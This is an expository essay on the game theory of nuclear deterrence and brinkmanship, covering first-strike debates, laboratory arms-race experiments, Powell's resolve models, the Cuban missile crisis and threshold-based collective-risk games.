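The threat of retaliation can deter an attack without being wholly believable. Suppose a state more aggressive than A or B would gain 20 from an unanswered strike and lose 95 if the victim retaliated. It will hold back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is more than about 17 per cent. To strike, it would have to be very confident that its victim would reason coolly and decide not to retaliate, and nobody has seen how a government behaves in the hours after losing its cities. This doubt protects a homeland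 better than it protects an ally, because a country that has not yet been attacked could lose its own cities by firing.

### Can game theory explain the absence of nuclear war?

Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, argues that assured retaliation cannot prevent attack if the players are rational and care only about themselves. He says that whenever a first strike has some chance of destroying the enemy's forces or its will to retaliate, the confrontation is a prisoner's dilemma, played only once because war would end the game. Attack is then the dominant strategy. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, did want the United States to attack the Soviet Union at once.

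According to Field, shifts in the military balance do little to weaken this reasoning, because the stronger side should strike to finish the enemy off and the weaker side should strike before it loses its weapons. Truman and Eisenhower seriously considered preventive war, though neither would approve an unprovoked surprise attack. Advocates of preventive war lost the argument again during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Field concludes that deterrence worked because people are not wholly rational or self-regarding. He points to laboratory experiments in which many players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

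Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, replies that Field has chosen the wrong game. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, neither player can retaliate against the other's move. Zagare keeps the same preferences, with each state ranking victory first, then peace, mutual war and defeat, but adds a second step. Both states first choose whether to attack, and if only one does, the other can then strike back.

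This game has two equilibria in which each player would want to carry out every threat it makes. In one, both states attack. In the other, both wait but would retaliate if attacked. Waiting is rational because an attack would lead to war, which each state ranks below peace, and retaliating is rational because a state under attack ranks mutual war above defeat. Peace is thus possible between two self-interested states that would each prefer to win.

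For Field's argument to hold, a first strike must have more than "some chance" of success. If we treat the ranks from 4 to 1 as amounts, peace is worth 3, and attacking a rival that waits is worth 4 if the rival cannot or will not retaliate and 2 if it does. Attacking is therefore better than peace only if retaliation is less than 50 per cent likely. If nuclear war is far worse than those ranks imply, a much smaller chance of retaliation is enough to deter. Zagare reports that peaceful equilibria still exist when each state is unsure whether the other would retaliate.

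Zagare's answer depends on what a devastated state prefers. If it would rather accept defeat than ruin the attacker too, the game becomes chicken, retaliation is irrational, and the state that moves first wins. Zagare accepts this, and criticises Schelling for starting from chicken and then treating leaders as rational when a threat deters them and irrational when they make one. But the ranking that makes retaliation rational is also an assumption about what governments would want after a catastrophe. Field denied that game theory can accommodate the long peace. Zagare shows that it can, but not that it predicts peace, since mutual attack is also an equilibrium and he says himself that deterrence need be neither robust nor nearly certain.

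Many strategists drew a bolder theory from the Cold War. Zagare and Kilgour (2000) describe it in *Perfect Deterrence* as the view that equal power and the enormous cost of nuclear war together make a deliberate war virtually impossible. They consider this flawed in both logic and evidence. Norman Angell also argued that war had become too costly in 1910, four years before the First World War. The terrible losses that all sides would suffer did not prevent that war, though no government in 1914 could expect the near-certain ruin that a nuclear second strike threatens.

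### The quarrel over fighting a nuclear war

Amadae (2015) writes in *Deterrence*, a chapter of her history of game theory, that the credibility problem also shaped American policy. Supporters of assured destruction thought the United States needed only enough secure weapons to ruin the Soviet Union in retaliation. Their opponents wanted forces and plans to fight a nuclear war at every level and win it, a doctrine that became known as "nuclear utilization targeting selection", or NUTS.

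The case for war-fighting started from the question of why a country would retaliate after a nuclear attack. A rational enemy may not believe in a second strike that can only kill civilians after everything is lost. The victim has a motive to retaliate if doing so would help it win the war or recover sooner than its enemy. In January 1974 President Nixon signed a memorandum that called for limited nuclear options and for targeting whatever the Soviet Union would need to recover. President Carter took office favouring a minimal deterrent, and Amadae observes that nobody could believe a man so scrupulous would order the slaughter that assured destruction required. In 1980 Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which prepared the country to fight a nuclear war that might last for weeks or months.

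Amadae thinks that, for the sake of a theory, the strategists ignored the fact that both superpowers had forces by the late 1960s that could survive a first strike, and that neither could keep a nuclear advantage over the other. Carter's own secretary of defence, Harold Brown, believed that even a tightly controlled use of nuclear weapons might grow into full-scale war. When a threat is more believable because the state making it expects to win, the other side may also see it as preparation for a first strike.

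The archives that Amadae cites show that the staff of Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, drafted the directive, and that James Schlesinger, Nixon's former secretary of defence, influenced it. The archives are weaker evidence that game theory persuaded these men, who may simply have distrusted the Soviet Union. The historian Brian Auten, whom Amadae disputes, believes that Carter's team changed its mind as it learned more about Soviet power. The targets changed less than the doctrine did, because American war plans had included most of the military targets since 1962. Whichever explanation is right, leaders who knew that war would ruin both sides kept looking for a way to win one, and the American and Soviet arsenals together passed 60,000 warheads in 1986.

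### Striking out of fear

Historians cannot rerun the Cold War with weaker retaliatory forces, but experimenters can change one feature of a game at a time and see whether people attack. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) introduced the "first-strike game", in which two players build up winnings round by round. At any point, either player may "deactivate" the other, who loses all earnings so far, earns much less from then on and can no longer strike back. The striker gains no money by doing this. Players who cared only about money would never strike, and both would keep their earnings.

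Abbink and de Haan designed four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of the other player's spite, and trust. They found no pure spite, but a strong fear of it led up to 80 per cent of subjects to strike. Trust between the players could reduce hostility considerably.

This game has the same structure as the example of the burglar on the staircase, but the players risk money instead of being shot. Whoever strikes first is permanently safe, so neither player has a second-strike capability. Both players have something to lose, and peace is the best outcome for both. Many still attacked because they feared malice from the other player, although hardly any players were malicious. The result is good evidence that reciprocal fear can lead real people to attack when a first strike disarms the victim. It also contradicts any simple claim that people will avoid a conflict that would hurt them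 both.

### Equal and unequal arsenals

Abbink and colleagues then added weapons to the game. They paired 228 students at Monash University for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for a dollar. In any round, a player could pay 1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the other player lost all the lottery money earned so far, plus 90 per cent of any later winnings. If the striker had fewer, only the striker suffered this loss, and if the two had equal numbers, both did.

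Equal arsenals represent mutual assured destruction, since a strike between equals ruins both sides. Unequal arsenals represent a world in which the stronger side can disarm the weaker one with a single strike. In theory, players who care only about money should neither buy rockets nor strike, but the actual players did both in all four versions of the game.

| Version | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on rockets per player (AU$) |
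|---|---|---|
| Both start with none, arsenals visible | 13 of 29 (45%) | 7.22 |
| Both start with none, rival's arsenal hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | 7.60 |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, arsenals visible | 21 of 30 (70%) | 2.43 |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, arsenals visible, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | 3.27 |

In the baseline version, with visible arsenals and an equal start, nobody struck while the two sides were level. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round, and all 12 stayed at peace. In the other 17, one player got ahead at some point, and 13 of these pairs ended in a strike. Nine of the 13 strikers attacked as soon as they led by one rocket. Six of the strikes came in the second round, the earliest a player could be ahead, so a player who chose not to arm at the start ran a serious risk.

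The 12 pairs that kept level in weapons avoided attack, but each player spent 12 dollars on weapons that nobody used, in an experiment that paid an average of 31.50. Both players in a pair would have earned more if neither had bought any, and the rules gave them no way to talk or to make a binding promise. When the experimenters asked the buyers in the baseline and hidden versions for their reasons, 82 per cent mentioned insurance or security and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to strike.

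The 12 peaceful pairs chose to keep level, and cautious people may be both more likely to arm steadily and less likely to attack. The head-start version avoids this problem, because the computer picked at random which player started half a rocket ahead. In that version, strikes rose from 45 to 70 per cent of pairs, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, and nine of the players given the lead struck in the first round. Yet a large lead could also keep the peace, though it left the weaker player vulnerable to the stronger one. Of the nine pairs that avoided a strike, seven kept at least one and a half rockets apart, while 15 of the 21 strikes came when the gap was only half a rocket.

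Hiding the arsenals reduced strikes the most, although players bought about as many rockets as before. A player who could not see the other's strength had to consider that an attack might be suicidal. In 16 pairs, one side had an advantage that neither player knew about, and it went unused. All three strikes in this version were between players with equal numbers of rockets, and each destroyed both players. In two of these cases, both sides had armed in every round but could not see that they were equal. Secrecy protected weaker players, but equally armed players were more reliably protected when they could see that they were equal.

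The last version kept the unequal start but let the players bargain over seven dollars in each round. A strike would end the bargaining permanently. Almost every deal in the peaceful pairs was an even split of $3.50 each, at least ten cents more than any lottery could pay. Strikes fell from 70 to 27 per cent of pairs. Spending on rockets did not fall, but it was already low. A modest gain from continued peace prevented many attacks, even though the stronger player could have attacked safely.

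Equality in this game stands in for second-strike capability, but a real state with fewer missiles than its rival can still retaliate if enough of them survive, as Schelling's 200 safe bombers illustrate. So the results do not imply that every numerical gap between nuclear powers invites an attack.

The rules also remove the credibility problem. When equals fought, the computer automatically ruined both, so no victim had to decide whether revenge was worthwhile. The experiment therefore tests whether people refrain from attacking when retaliation is certain. It cannot help settle the dispute between Field and Zagare over whether retaliation would come.

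### When more weapons mean more destruction

In the arms-race game, the damage from a strike did not depend on how many rockets the players had. In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues studied what changes when damage does depend on the players' arms. In their model, two parties contest a resource worth *Y* in each of *n* rounds. They first buy arms, *a* for one side and *b* for the other. If they cooperate, they divide the resource in proportion to their arms and pay for those arms again every round. If they fight, they pay for arms only once, but part of the resource is permanently lost and the winner takes the rest in every round. Each side's chance of winning is proportional to its arms.

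Suppose first that a fight destroys a fixed share *k* of the resource, however heavily the two sides are armed. Cooperation then pays when

*Y* > (*n* − 1)(*a* + *b*) / (*nk*).

More arms make this condition harder to meet, because an armed peace costs more each round while a fight is no more destructive than before. Now suppose that each unit of arms destroys a share *k*, so that a fight destroys *k*(*a* + *b*) in all. The condition becomes

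*Y* > (*n* − 1) / (*nk*).

The arms have dropped out. They still make peace more expensive, but they make war worse by exactly enough to cancel this.

In the experiment, 108 students at George Mason University played for a resource worth 100 experimental dollars a round, over four rounds on average. Each player could buy up to five units of arms at 10 experimental dollars each, and saw what their opponent had bought before choosing between peace and conflict. With these numbers, the right-hand side of the second condition is 75, so cooperation should be worthwhile at any level of arms. The right-hand side of the first condition is 75 times the total number of units, so cooperation should fail once the two sides have two units between them.

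Subjects chose conflict 72.4 per cent of the time when the damage was fixed and 37.5 per cent of the time when it grew with arms. Cooperation therefore more than doubled, from 27.6 to 62.5 per cent of choices. Smith and colleagues describe this as a rise of "nearly a third", meaning the gap of about 32 percentage points in their statistical comparison.

The two versions of the experiment differed both in whether arms affected the damage from a fight and in how much damage a fight did. In one version, damage was fixed at 10 dollars. In the other, it grew with arms, and subjects bought three units each on average, so a typical fight would have destroyed about 60 dollars. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of linking damage to arms from the effect of greater damage. This hardly matters for the claim about shared danger, because either way people chose to fight less often when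 they expected a fight to destroy more of what they were fighting over. The result is among the better evidence for that claim.

Greater destructiveness made the subjects less willing to fight, but they kept buying the weapons that made fighting so destructive. In the predicted equilibrium with growing damage, each side buys two units of weapons and earns 120 over four rounds, while two unarmed parties who shared the resource would earn 200 each. At three units each, roughly what the subjects bought, each side earns 80.

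When the price of arms rose from 10 to 30 dollars, subjects bought fewer and fought more. Conflict rose from 37.5 to 55 per cent of choices when damage grew with arms. In the model, this happens because peace requires both sides to keep paying for arms, while a winner can stop, so more expensive weapons raise the cost of peace. An agreement that let both sides buy fewer weapons would lower that cost, so the result is not an argument against arms control.

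### From students to states

A student who strikes in these games takes a stranger's money. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that this, though cruel by laboratory standards, is nothing like annihilating a country. The difference in scale could make leaders more or less likely to strike than students. They should be far more reluctant to kill millions than a student is to press a button, but they also have far more to fear from waiting too long. The percentages from these games therefore can't safely be applied to leaders. Comparisons between versions of a game are more useful, because the stakes are equally small in each version.

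Governments also have advisers, intelligence services and time to study the game. Abbink and colleagues suggest that leaders with highly rational think tanks might come close to the unarmed peace that theory predicts for their game, but that a slight doubt about the other side's rationality can upset it. The superpowers had such advisers for forty years and armed throughout. In 1967, at the height of its spending, the United States put 9.1 per cent of its national income into defence. The students, who bought rockets for safety and seldom used them against an equal, behaved much like the states in this respect.

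Results from studies of real disputes are less clear. Abbink and colleagues cite statistical work in which war was less likely when both states had nuclear weapons than when only one did, but they also cite a later study that contradicts it. There are few pairs of nuclear states to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

In wargames, players respond to a realistic crisis instead of a table of payoffs. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* reports on games about cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons, and suggests that overconfidence may matter as well as fear. A government that wrongly believes it has disabled its rival's missiles could attack without feeling threatened. In the terms of the invented example, it would expect to lose 10 from a first strike when it would actually lose 95.

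Schelling did not think of a government as a single player, because its decisions in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room, which studies someone has finished, and officers who hold delegated authority. Laboratory experiments remove most of this, but not all. One of the three strikes against a hidden arsenal came in the first round, when neither player had a rocket, and it ruined both players. The participant who launched it had heard the instructions read aloud and taken a quiz on the rules, and admitted afterwards that it was a mistake.

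## Bargaining by risking a disaster nobody wants

Secure retaliatory forces make a deliberate nuclear attack suicidal, but they don't resolve the disputes that might lead to one. Two states that can destroy each other may still want control of the same city. Neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over it, because the war would ruin both. But either can put pressure on the other by making such a war more likely, a tactic strategists call brinkmanship.

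### Threatening to slip

Schelling explained the idea with two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. If one threatens to jump unless he gets his way, the other will not believe him. But if he moves closer to the edge, where a loose stone or a gust of wind might take them both over, the other may give in to get them both back to safe ground.

A state can put pressure on a rival by starting a blockade or a small war that might get out of hand through a false alarm or an officer who exceeds his orders. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". It can be believable where a threat of certain war is not, because a government might accept a 2 per cent chance of ruin for something it badly wants. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) describes brinkmanship as "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". The danger must be high enough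 to make the rival comply and low enough for the threatener to bear. It must also stop when the rival complies, or the rival would gain nothing by complying.

Both climbers are pivotal, since either can end the danger at once by giving way. Each still holds out, as in the game of chicken, hoping the other will yield. Each has leverage over the other because the disaster would hurt both.

### The greatest risk a side will run

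Suppose a state gains *v* if its rival backs down and loses *c* if it backs down itself. Let *L* be how much worse the disaster would be than backing down, so that a disaster means a total loss of *c* + *L*. If running a risk *r* were certain to bring victory whenever disaster did not strike, holding on would be worth (1 − *r*)*v* − *r*(*c* + *L*). Backing down is worth −*c*. Holding on is therefore at least as good as long as

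*r* ≤ (*v* + *c*) / (*v* + *c* + *L*).

In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) calls this greatest acceptable risk the state's resolve. The table shows how resolve changes with *L* when *v* and *c* are both 10.

| Extra loss from disaster (*L*) | Greatest risk the state will run | Expected extra loss at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 10 |
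| 100 | 17% | 16.7 |
| 980 | 2% | 19.6 |
| 9,980 | 0.2% | 19.96 |

The popular argument is right that a worse disaster makes the state more careful, but the acceptable risk never reaches zero while the state has something to win or lose in the quarrel. The expected loss in the last column rises towards 20, the whole difference between winning and backing down, because a state that cares that much about the outcome will accept up to that much expected harm. More terrible weapons may therefore make disasters rarer without reducing the average harm at the highest risk the state will accept. *L* also includes only what the state cares about, so a state that ignores what a nuclear war would do to neutral countries will run more risk than those countries would choose.

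Making the disaster less terrible raises the risk a state will accept. Powell applied the formula to an American missile defence that would reduce the damage from an attack. In the second row of the table, the total loss in a disaster is 110, and a defence that halved it would raise the greatest acceptable risk from 17 to 31 per cent. The United States would then press its interests harder. Powell found that, unless the defence were extremely effective, this would make a nuclear weapon more likely to hit the United States in a crisis, even allowing for the missiles intercepted. This result holds even if nobody overestimates the defence.

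### Who backs down

In Powell's model, there is no crisis if both states know each other's resolve. Suppose A will run a risk of up to 17 per cent and B up to 10 per cent. B knows that A can outlast it, so it gives way at once rather than after some pointless danger. The states need not know the exact figures, as long as both know which is more resolute. Powell concludes that a small nuclear power can usually deter the United States from overthrowing its government, because its rulers will risk more to survive than the United States will risk to remove them.

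A crisis occurs only when two states each think they are probably the more resolute. In the model, each state knows its own resolve but can only estimate the probabilities for its rival's. Each chooses how high it will let the risk of disaster rise before it quits, and the risk grows until the less resolute state reaches its limit or disaster strikes. Powell compares this to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but both bidders pay the second-highest bid. In a crisis, the winner and the loser have likewise run the same risk of disaster.

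Since a state that loses has still run the risk of disaster, states run much less risk than their resolve would allow. Powell gives the example of two states that each think there is a 50-50 chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. The formula gives the risk worth running for certain victory, but in a real crisis, holding out a little longer only slightly improves the chance that the rival will quit. Powell notes that critics have sometimes cited leaders' reluctance to run risks as evidence against brinkmanship, although the model predicts it.

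As the crisis goes on, each side learns that the other is tougher than it first thought, until one decides that further risk is not worthwhile. The danger is greatest when it is unclear which side is more determined.

Powell also reports the economist Barry Nalebuff's finding that the total risk the two sides run does not depend on how fast the danger grows. If each day of a crisis is twice as dangerous, the states quit sooner. The same reasoning implies that they hold out longer if each day is safer.

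In this model, a state gains from seeming tough because a rival who believes it will back down sooner. Each government therefore has a reason to hide how much it fears the shared disaster. A leader who admits to being terrified of nuclear war may only invite more pressure, although Russell hoped that understanding the danger would bring enemies together.

### Armies that can win and armies that can slip

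In the standard model, a crisis is purely a contest of resolve, and armies play no part. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, adds a trade-off between power and risk. A state that sends more troops is more likely to prevail on the ground, but also more likely to set off an escalation nobody wants. The more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side, the less force the challenger uses.

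This model also formalizes the stability-instability paradox. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, describes the paradox as an unintended effect of deterrence. Because nuclear weapons deter a large war, a state may attack on a small scale, believing its opponent will not dare to escalate. A common example of the paradox is the Kargil War of 1999, in which India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. In Powell's model, when extra force adds more to the nuclear risk, very violent conflicts become less likely and minor ones more likely. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger can exploit this trade-off if it has a conventional option that would succeed without crossing the thresholds at which it expects escalation.

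Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, questions whether more troops always mean more nuclear risk. An accident is more likely in a longer war, and wars between equals usually last longer than one-sided ones. In his model, the chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is highest when the two sides are evenly matched. If that chance is 3 per cent for an even fight, then under his assumptions it is only about 1 per cent for a war that one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Adding troops therefore increases the danger if it brings the weaker side level, and reduces it if it makes one side dominant.

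In Schram's model, a defender first chooses how heavily to arm, a challenger then decides whether to seize something, and the defender finally decides whether to fight for it. Deterrence requires that the defender be willing to fight and that the challenger prefer giving up to fighting. Accidental escalation makes war worse for both, so the defender becomes less willing to fight and the challenger more willing to give up.

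Which effect matters depends on how much the two sides value the prize. Suppose fighting costs each side 10 per unit of time, and the risk of a nuclear accident adds an expected 5. Under Schram's formulas, with the constant for how quickly wars end set to 1, the defender is willing to fight if its chance of winning is at least 1 minus the ratio of the prize's value to the cost. The challenger is deterred if the defender's chance of winning is at least that ratio.

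| Value of the prize to each side | Chance of winning the defender needs, no nuclear risk | With nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 80% |
| 9 | 90% | 60% |

When the prize is worth 3, both the challenger and the defender are easy to frighten. The defender must arm more heavily to convince the challenger that it will fight, and may give up the prize instead. When the prize is worth 9, the defender would fight despite the extra danger, which helps it deter the challenger. Schram suggests that nuclear risk helped the West protect West Germany with fewer troops than it would otherwise have needed, but could make less valued places harder to defend.

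Schram finds that a higher nuclear risk always makes war less likely. This supports the view that the common loss deters attack, though some wars are avoided because the defender lets the challenger take what it wants. When war does occur, the same risk can lead a strong defender to use more force to finish quickly. Schram's main example is Hungary in 1956, where the Soviet Union sent in 30,000 troops and crushed a revolution in eight days. The speed fits his theory, but Moscow would have had good reason to end the revolt quickly even without nuclear weapons. Schram also assumes that only the defender can arm, and says that some results may not hold if the challenger can arm too.

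### Does the larger arsenal win?

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that nuclear superiority increases resolve. In terms of the formula, a state with a much larger arsenal might suffer less in a nuclear war, which would reduce its *L* and let it run more risk. By contrast, if both sides would be ruined anyway, more warheads should not help either of them in a contest of nerve. In data on 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises, Kroenig found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional forces. He also found some support for the importance of the political stakes.

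In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins et al. re-analysed the data and called the finding "extremely unrobust", because it disappeared under other reasonable ways of coding and modelling the cases. They point instead to an assured second-strike capability. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013), Kroenig defended his claim against Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who reject it in their own study.

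Other researchers have found that nuclear weapons have no effect on crises, a limited effect or a substantial one. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes the disagreement partly to differences in how crises work. There are also so few cases that reclassifying who "won" in a handful of them can change the result. Kroenig's mechanism is plausible when one side could limit the damage to itself, but the statistics do not show that nuclear superiority generally wins crises.

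### Leaders who still have a choice

Schelling's threat works only if events can slip out of control. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, from a forum of security scholars, notes that the threat depends on a strong possibility of a war that nobody decides to start. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), object that this loss of control is rarely automatic. A ship may fire by mistake or a radar may give a false warning, but a person must still decide whether to answer with nuclear weapons. The standard theory leaves this decision out because no rational leader would choose mutual destruction.

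Pauly and McDermott argue that leaders' decisions are part of the risk. They trace the danger to accidents, to leaders losing control of themselves, and to leaders losing control of others. A frightened leader may overreact to an accident. A humiliated one may lose his temper, or may see malice in something an enemy soldier did without orders. Nobody can be sure how a leader will behave under such strain, and this uncertainty gives the threat its force even when leaders keep full control of their weapons.

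This account better explains where the danger comes from, and it weakens the formula. Resolve would no longer be a fixed number that a government calculates from *v*, *c* and *L*, because a leader's anger or exhaustion could change it during a single night. The account is also harder to test. Fear may make one leader withdraw and another strike, so a theory based on emotion can fit almost any outcome unless it specifies beforehand which to expect.

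Perkovich adds that leaders manipulate the horror of nuclear war, and that this horror may affect people in ways that multiplying probability by damage does not capture. The broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich thinks most were frightening allusions without a change in the readiness of Russia's forces. But in late September and early October 2022, while Russia faced a severe defeat around Kherson, there was evidence that its military leaders were preparing for the possible use of nuclear weapons.

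Pressure also works only if the rival notices it. In 1969 Richard Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert to get Moscow to press North Vietnam for concessions. According to Perkovich, neither government appeared to be affected. Such an alert carries some risk of an accident whether or not it persuades anyone.

### Thirteen days in October

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the standard test of these ideas. The Soviet Union had secretly begun to install about 40 missiles in Cuba, at a time when very few of its missiles at home could reach the United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted to protect Cuba from invasion and to gain an advantage in the dispute over Berlin. He expected President Kennedy to accept the missiles once they were in place. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and feared that accepting them would weaken the Western position in Berlin.

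Kennedy's advisers at first discussed only military attacks. By 20 October most of them preferred a naval blockade, and he announced it two days later. The blockade could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, but Dixit and colleagues interpret it as creating a danger that would grow until Khrushchev withdrew them.

Events on 27 October came close to what Schelling had described. A Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba after a local commander interpreted his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. The crew of a Soviet submarine near the blockade line considered firing a nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know was aboard. Firing required the consent of three officers, and one, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. The American general Curtis LeMay had sent nuclear bombers beyond their normal turning points without the president's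 knowledge.

In each of these incidents someone still had a choice, as Pauly and McDermott would expect. Arkhipov refused, and Khrushchev answered the American flights with a protest. These cases show that people can stop an accident from becoming a war, but they are weak evidence that people reliably will, since researchers can study the crisis calmly only because none of these choices led to war.

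Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 per cent on the day the blockade began, and others say he later put it at between one in three and even. If he knowingly accepted a one-in-three risk, the formula implies that he thought the loss from nuclear war, compared with backing down, was at most twice the gain from winning, which is hard to believe. More probably, neither leader chose so much danger. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, recalled that he and his superiors had put the risk between one in a thousand and one in a hundred because they did not know how much control the leaders had lost. The leaders themselves were slow to realise how much they had lost. Powell's model assumes that each side knows how fast the danger is growing, but neither side knew this in Cuba.

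Dixit and colleagues built a version of the game with 13 daily steps. Each side can concede or hold out, without knowing how bad the other thinks a war would be. If neither side concedes, they set the chance of disaster at 1 per cent on the first day, 20 per cent when the blockade began and 75 per cent on 27 October. On 28 October disaster is certain, because they assume the United States would then have invaded. A tenth of the possible leaders on each side would never concede. With these figures, the crisis has about a 58 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

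The calculation shows how daily risks build up while each side waits for the other, but its inputs are admittedly guesses, so we cannot use it to estimate how likely war was in 1962. It also overstates the leaders' helplessness, since in the model a side can reduce the danger only by conceding. In the actual crisis, both governments reduced the danger while they went on bargaining. Moscow ordered the ships with the most sensitive cargo to stop or turn back, and the US Navy let a tanker through without boarding it.

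Soviet records give the clearest evidence that fear of a disaster for both sides persuaded the Soviet leaders to give way, but not immediately. On 22 October, before Kennedy's speech, the leadership decided not to let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October it was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. But it also agreed to "look around" for a better deal, and two days later it publicly asked for the removal of American missiles from Turkey. The most dangerous day of the crisis therefore came after the Soviet leaders had found terms they could accept.

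On 28 October Khrushchev announced on the radio that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove from Turkey obsolete missiles that his government already wanted to replace. Khrushchev seems to have decided before he received the offer on Turkey, so the extra days of danger may have gained him nothing. That offer was void if the Soviets mentioned it in public. This secrecy makes sense in Powell's model, where a visible concession would damage a valuable reputation for toughness.

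The outcome partly fits Kroenig's claim, because the side with far more nuclear weapons won the public concession. But Kennedy moved away from an air strike partly because the CIA believed that some of the missiles in Cuba were ready to fire and could kill large numbers of Americans. The risk that a few missiles would survive a strike was enough to restrain him, despite American nuclear superiority.

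### The hotline and the test ban

Within a year the two governments reached two limited agreements. In June 1963 they agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

Fear left over from the crisis explains the hotline well. Messages had taken hours to arrive, and the two leaders had resorted to public radio to announce the settlement. A direct link helped both sides avoid a war neither wanted, and it didn't require them to admit inspectors or give up weapons. As in the stag hunt, neither government could gain by refusing if the other agreed.

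The hotline's effect on the total danger is less certain. Nalebuff's result implies that if a faster link only made each day of a crisis safer, leaders would hold out longer and run the same risk overall. The link would help more if each side used it to learn early on what the other would accept, since uncertainty about resolve starts the crisis in Powell's model.

The crisis explains the test ban less completely. Talks on a ban had begun in 1958, and in August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain had proposed a treaty banning the same tests. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal but agreed to such a ban a year later. The crisis may well account for the change, but Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, radioactive fallout had alarmed people in many countries, and both superpowers wanted to make it harder for other states to build nuclear bombs.

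The same negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban, which would also have covered underground tests. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Moscow, which regarded inspection as spying, would allow no more than three. Both sides had just lived through the same danger, which was equally great whichever treaty they discussed. They signed the partial ban, which each could check from outside the other's territory and which let both keep developing their weapons.

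Both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. France and China did not sign, and both later tested bombs in the atmosphere. Neither 1963 agreement limited missiles or warheads, or restricted the alerts and blockades a state could use to create another crisis. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

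## Disasters with a threshold: treaty theory and experiments

Either government could have ended the danger in the Cuban missile crisis by giving way, but no single party can end a danger that builds up from the actions of many. Some of these dangers also have a threshold, a level at which gradual harm turns into catastrophe. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Barrett (2013) gives the example of debris orbiting the Earth. Beyond a critical amount, one more collision could set off a cascade that makes that part of space unusable.

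A threshold could make cooperation easier, because when the parties are doing just enough to avoid disaster, any one of them would cause it by doing less. Researchers have tested this idea in the laboratory, mostly with climate change in mind, by giving small groups of people money that they could lose together.

### Six players and 120 euros

The best-known of these games is the collective-risk dilemma, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Each of six players received 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, every player put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund, without talking to the others. Nobody could get a refund. If the fund held at least 120 euros at the end, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. Otherwise, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing it all.

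The game is a stag hunt, with two equilibria in which all six players do the same thing. In one, everyone pays 2 euros a round, the fund reaches 120 euros and each player keeps 20. A player who paid nothing while the others paid their share would have 40 euros but only a 10 per cent chance of keeping them, which is worth 4 euros on average. In the other equilibrium, nobody pays and each player can also expect 4 euros. A player who started paying alone would gain nothing, because one player's 40 euros cannot fill the fund.

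Milinski and colleagues also ran the game with lower risks, using ten groups for each.

| Chance of losing everything if the target is missed | Expected euros each if nobody pays | Euros each if everyone pays 2 a round | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 36 | 20 | 0 of 10 |

The groups that failed at a 10 per cent risk acted reasonably, since an average of 36 euros is better than a certain 20. At 50 per cent the averages are equal, so only players who dislike gambling have a reason to pay. The disaster is clearly worth preventing only at 90 per cent, and more groups did prevent it there, but half still failed, even though they came close to the target. Coming close left them worse off than if nobody had paid. In a group that collects 114 euros in equal shares, each player has 21 euros left and can expect to keep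 2.10, compared with 4 euros if nobody pays.

### A treaty that nature enforces

Barrett thinks these groups failed because they could not communicate, let alone negotiate a treaty. In his theory, countries first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then choose their contributions together, and the non-members respond.

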